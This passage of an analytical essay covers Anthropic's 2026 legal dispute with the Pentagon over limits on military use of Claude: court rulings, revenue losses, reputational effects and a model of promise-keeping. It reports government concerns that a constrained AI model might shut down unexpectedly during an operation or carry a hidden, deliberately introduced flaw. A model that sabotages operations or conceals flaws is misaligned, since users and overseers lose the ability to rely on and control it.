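| 26 March | Judge Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
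| 27 August | Judge Lin ruled that the measures before her were unlawful |
| 25 September | The appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could expose its systems to spying or sabotage. Anthropic was the only American company to have received one by September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

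Rivals were ready to take Anthropic's place. Hegseth had told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies stopped using Claude within days, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove it. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

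But the government was still interested in Claude. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a new contract, telling him, "I think we are very close here." In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. Judge Lin had blocked the general ban by then, but her ruling did not require the agencies to use the model. A large gain in capability seems to have mattered more to them than the dispute.

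### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's main argument is that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its equipment, and that a supplier should not have a veto. The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD radio.

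The Pentagon also worried about emergencies. One of its officials said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that the military depends on. The concern is reasonable because the two sides could disagree, in the middle of an operation, about what counts as autonomous warfare.

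Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself. On surveillance, it said AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A use can be lawful mainly because Congress has not yet considered it, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy the company. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

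Both sides accept that the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic. Thayer, who supports the government, says a company may decline the government's business, and Judge Lin says the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. They disagree about whether the Pentagon could also label Anthropic a security risk.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so two courts reviewed his decision. Judge Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had not given the company a proper chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk as defined in the law before her, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

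Judge Lin relied partly on the government's inconsistent behavior. Three days before announcing the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The Pentagon wrote its four-page justification only after the announcement. Lin concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

The appeals court in Washington was more willing to trust the Pentagon's judgment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

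The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors work on. Judge Lin's ruling blocks both the ban across the rest of the government and the order that contractors end all business with Anthropic. The government's appeal against her earlier injunction was still open in October. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing in Washington, arguing that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day that it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

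Congress could also settle the question. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defense bill under consideration in July would stop the Pentagon from designating a US company for declining contract terms.

### What the refusal cost

Most of the figures for Anthropic's losses are forecasts that its executives gave the courts. They overlap, so they cannot be added together.

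| What was at stake | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| The July 2025 agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | The most the Pentagon could have spent |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | A loss that Anthropic expected immediately |
| Expected sales to the public sector | More than $500 million a year | Revenue at risk if defense contractors also left |
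| Anthropic's revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions" of dollars | A forecast that assumes all the measures stayed in force |

The two middle figures come from The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*, and the last comes from a declaration that Judge Lin cites.

The declarations don't establish Anthropic's claim, reported by Reuters, that it has already lost billions, because they describe what would happen if the measures continued, and Judge Lin blocked most of the measures after 27 days. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon cancelled the original contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says it did, but the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

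The clearest realized loss in Judge Lin's ruling came from a partner that switched models for its Food and Drug Administration work. The partner's contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, but Judge Lin didn't state how much of that Anthropic lost. More than 100 business customers also contacted the company, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". The analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) in March that businesses were putting "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic, though paused projects may resume.

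These sums look small beside Anthropic's later revenue. A loss of $150 million a year is about $38 million a quarter, or 0.2% of the $16.8 billion in revenue the company reported for the third quarter of 2026. A loss of $500 million a year would be 0.7%. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion over the last ten months of the year, the loss would be about $900 million a quarter, or 5%. The appeals court had some reason in April to call the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

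The percentages would have been higher in March, when Anthropic was smaller. Its executives also said that annualized revenue from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December and January, and that they expected it to bring in billions over five years. The largest cost of the dispute may be government work that Anthropic never gets the chance to win, which its accounts will not show as a loss.

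### What Anthropic gained

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store, ahead of ChatGPT. In an article republished by LightSource, Barbara Booth says the dispute helped Anthropic's brand with consumers.

The timing makes a connection likely, but the ranking is weak evidence of a lasting reward. It compares apps over a short period and doesn't show how many people kept using Claude or paid for it. Some may have downloaded Claude because the president had just made it famous. Others may have wanted to protest against Trump, or against OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, without caring much about Anthropic's safety promises.

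Cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions would be better evidence, because those customers would have given something up. But there are no public figures on how many people cancelled because of the dispute and then stayed with Claude. Even a large number would be hard to interpret, since a developer that had never worked with the military might have attracted the same protesters.

Anthropic also gained business customers that spring and overtook OpenAI in some measures of workplace use. Claude Code is a more obvious explanation than the refusal, and large companies usually take more than a few weeks to choose a supplier. The government's lawyers argued from this growth that the designation had not damaged Anthropic's reputation. Judge Lin gave the argument little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. For the same reason, the growth doesn't show that customers rewarded the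 refusal.

Anthropic may also have benefited from the support of people who don't buy AI. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic in court, warning that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology. If Anthropic's stand makes it easier to hire such people, that could be quite valuable, but nobody has measured this effect.

### When customers want opposite things

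In the reputation condition, customers either punish a broken promise or ignore it. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping one. Suppose a developer would lose m in profit every quarter from customers who object if it breaks a promise, and c every quarter from customers who object if it keeps it. If everyone knows what it did and breaking the promise brings no other gain, the developer does better by keeping it only when

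m > c

The weight on future profit, δ, drops out because both losses continue from quarter to quarter. Patience therefore doesn't help an honest developer here, though it does when the temptation is a single quick gain. The result depends on which group of customers is worth more.

A large buyer has an advantage over a scattered public. Replacing $150 million a year in Pentagon sales would take 625,000 new subscribers at $20 a month. The Pentagon can withdraw its business with one decision, while each new subscriber has to hear about the dispute, care about it and keep paying.

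Hegseth's order to contractors would have made the difference far larger. To replace $3 billion over ten months, Anthropic would need 15 million new subscribers. The government tried to take away other companies' business as well as its own, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Judge Lin treated this as a use of the state's power to govern rather than its power to choose suppliers. Part of the cost therefore shows what an angry government can do and is weak evidence of how a normal market treats a company that keeps its word.

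The dispute complicates the hope that a few very large buyers could make AI developers more careful. A government can use its influence to remove safeguards as well as demand them, and a new administration may want the opposite of what the previous one wanted.

The refusal still gave customers useful information, because it was expensive. In the earlier example, the customer's confidence that Anthropic was steadfast fell from 50% to 20% when the company withdrew its promise to pause. If a steadfast developer had an 80% chance of refusing the Pentagon and an opportunistic one had a 20% chance, the refusal would raise that confidence back to 50%. But the customer may be wrong to treat steadfastness as a single trait, since Anthropic could be firm about how others use its models and still be flexible about how fast it builds them.

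The Pentagon drew a different conclusion from the same conduct. It said a company with such strong views might secretly alter a model to match them. So if a public record accurately showed that Anthropic had kept a promise under pressure, buyers would disagree about whether this counted for or against the company, and an overall score would hide their disagreement.

### Limits in the contract and tests behind the model

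The dispute was about limits on use, which differ from most promises in a safety framework. The Pentagon objected because it understood both limits. It could read them before it signed, and it did not need a rating or an outside evaluator to know what Anthropic was offering.

When a contract limits how a model is used, the seller is the one who can't check compliance. Judge Lin describes the limits as "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never find out if an official broke the terms, and it cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Its refusal also would not prevent the military from using a rival's model for the same purpose. The public record shows that Anthropic refused to sign, but not that this prevented any harm.

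Buyers usually can't see how well a seller did its safety testing, but the Pentagon can check for itself in ways few businesses could. It and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new version before approving it, by giving the model realistic tasks and comparing its answers with those of people and other models.

Even so, the government argued that its tests might not be enough. It first said Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. After the company explained that it had no such access, the government argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Judges on the appeals court were sympathetic. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

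The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of this kind, but said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic. If that was sincere, reputation matters even to a buyer with its own testers, because the buyer must rely on it for what they can't detect. If Judge Lin is right that officials mainly wanted to punish a critic, we can learn much less from the case about how buyers judge qualities they can't test.

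Customers are also less likely to disagree about testing than about limits on use. The Pentagon wanted Claude without the two limits, but nothing in its case suggests it wanted a less carefully tested model. A bank, a hospital and an army can all benefit from knowing that a model will do what they ask. They may not want to wait or pay for every test, but a developer is unlikely to lose a contract for keeping a promise to test its model.
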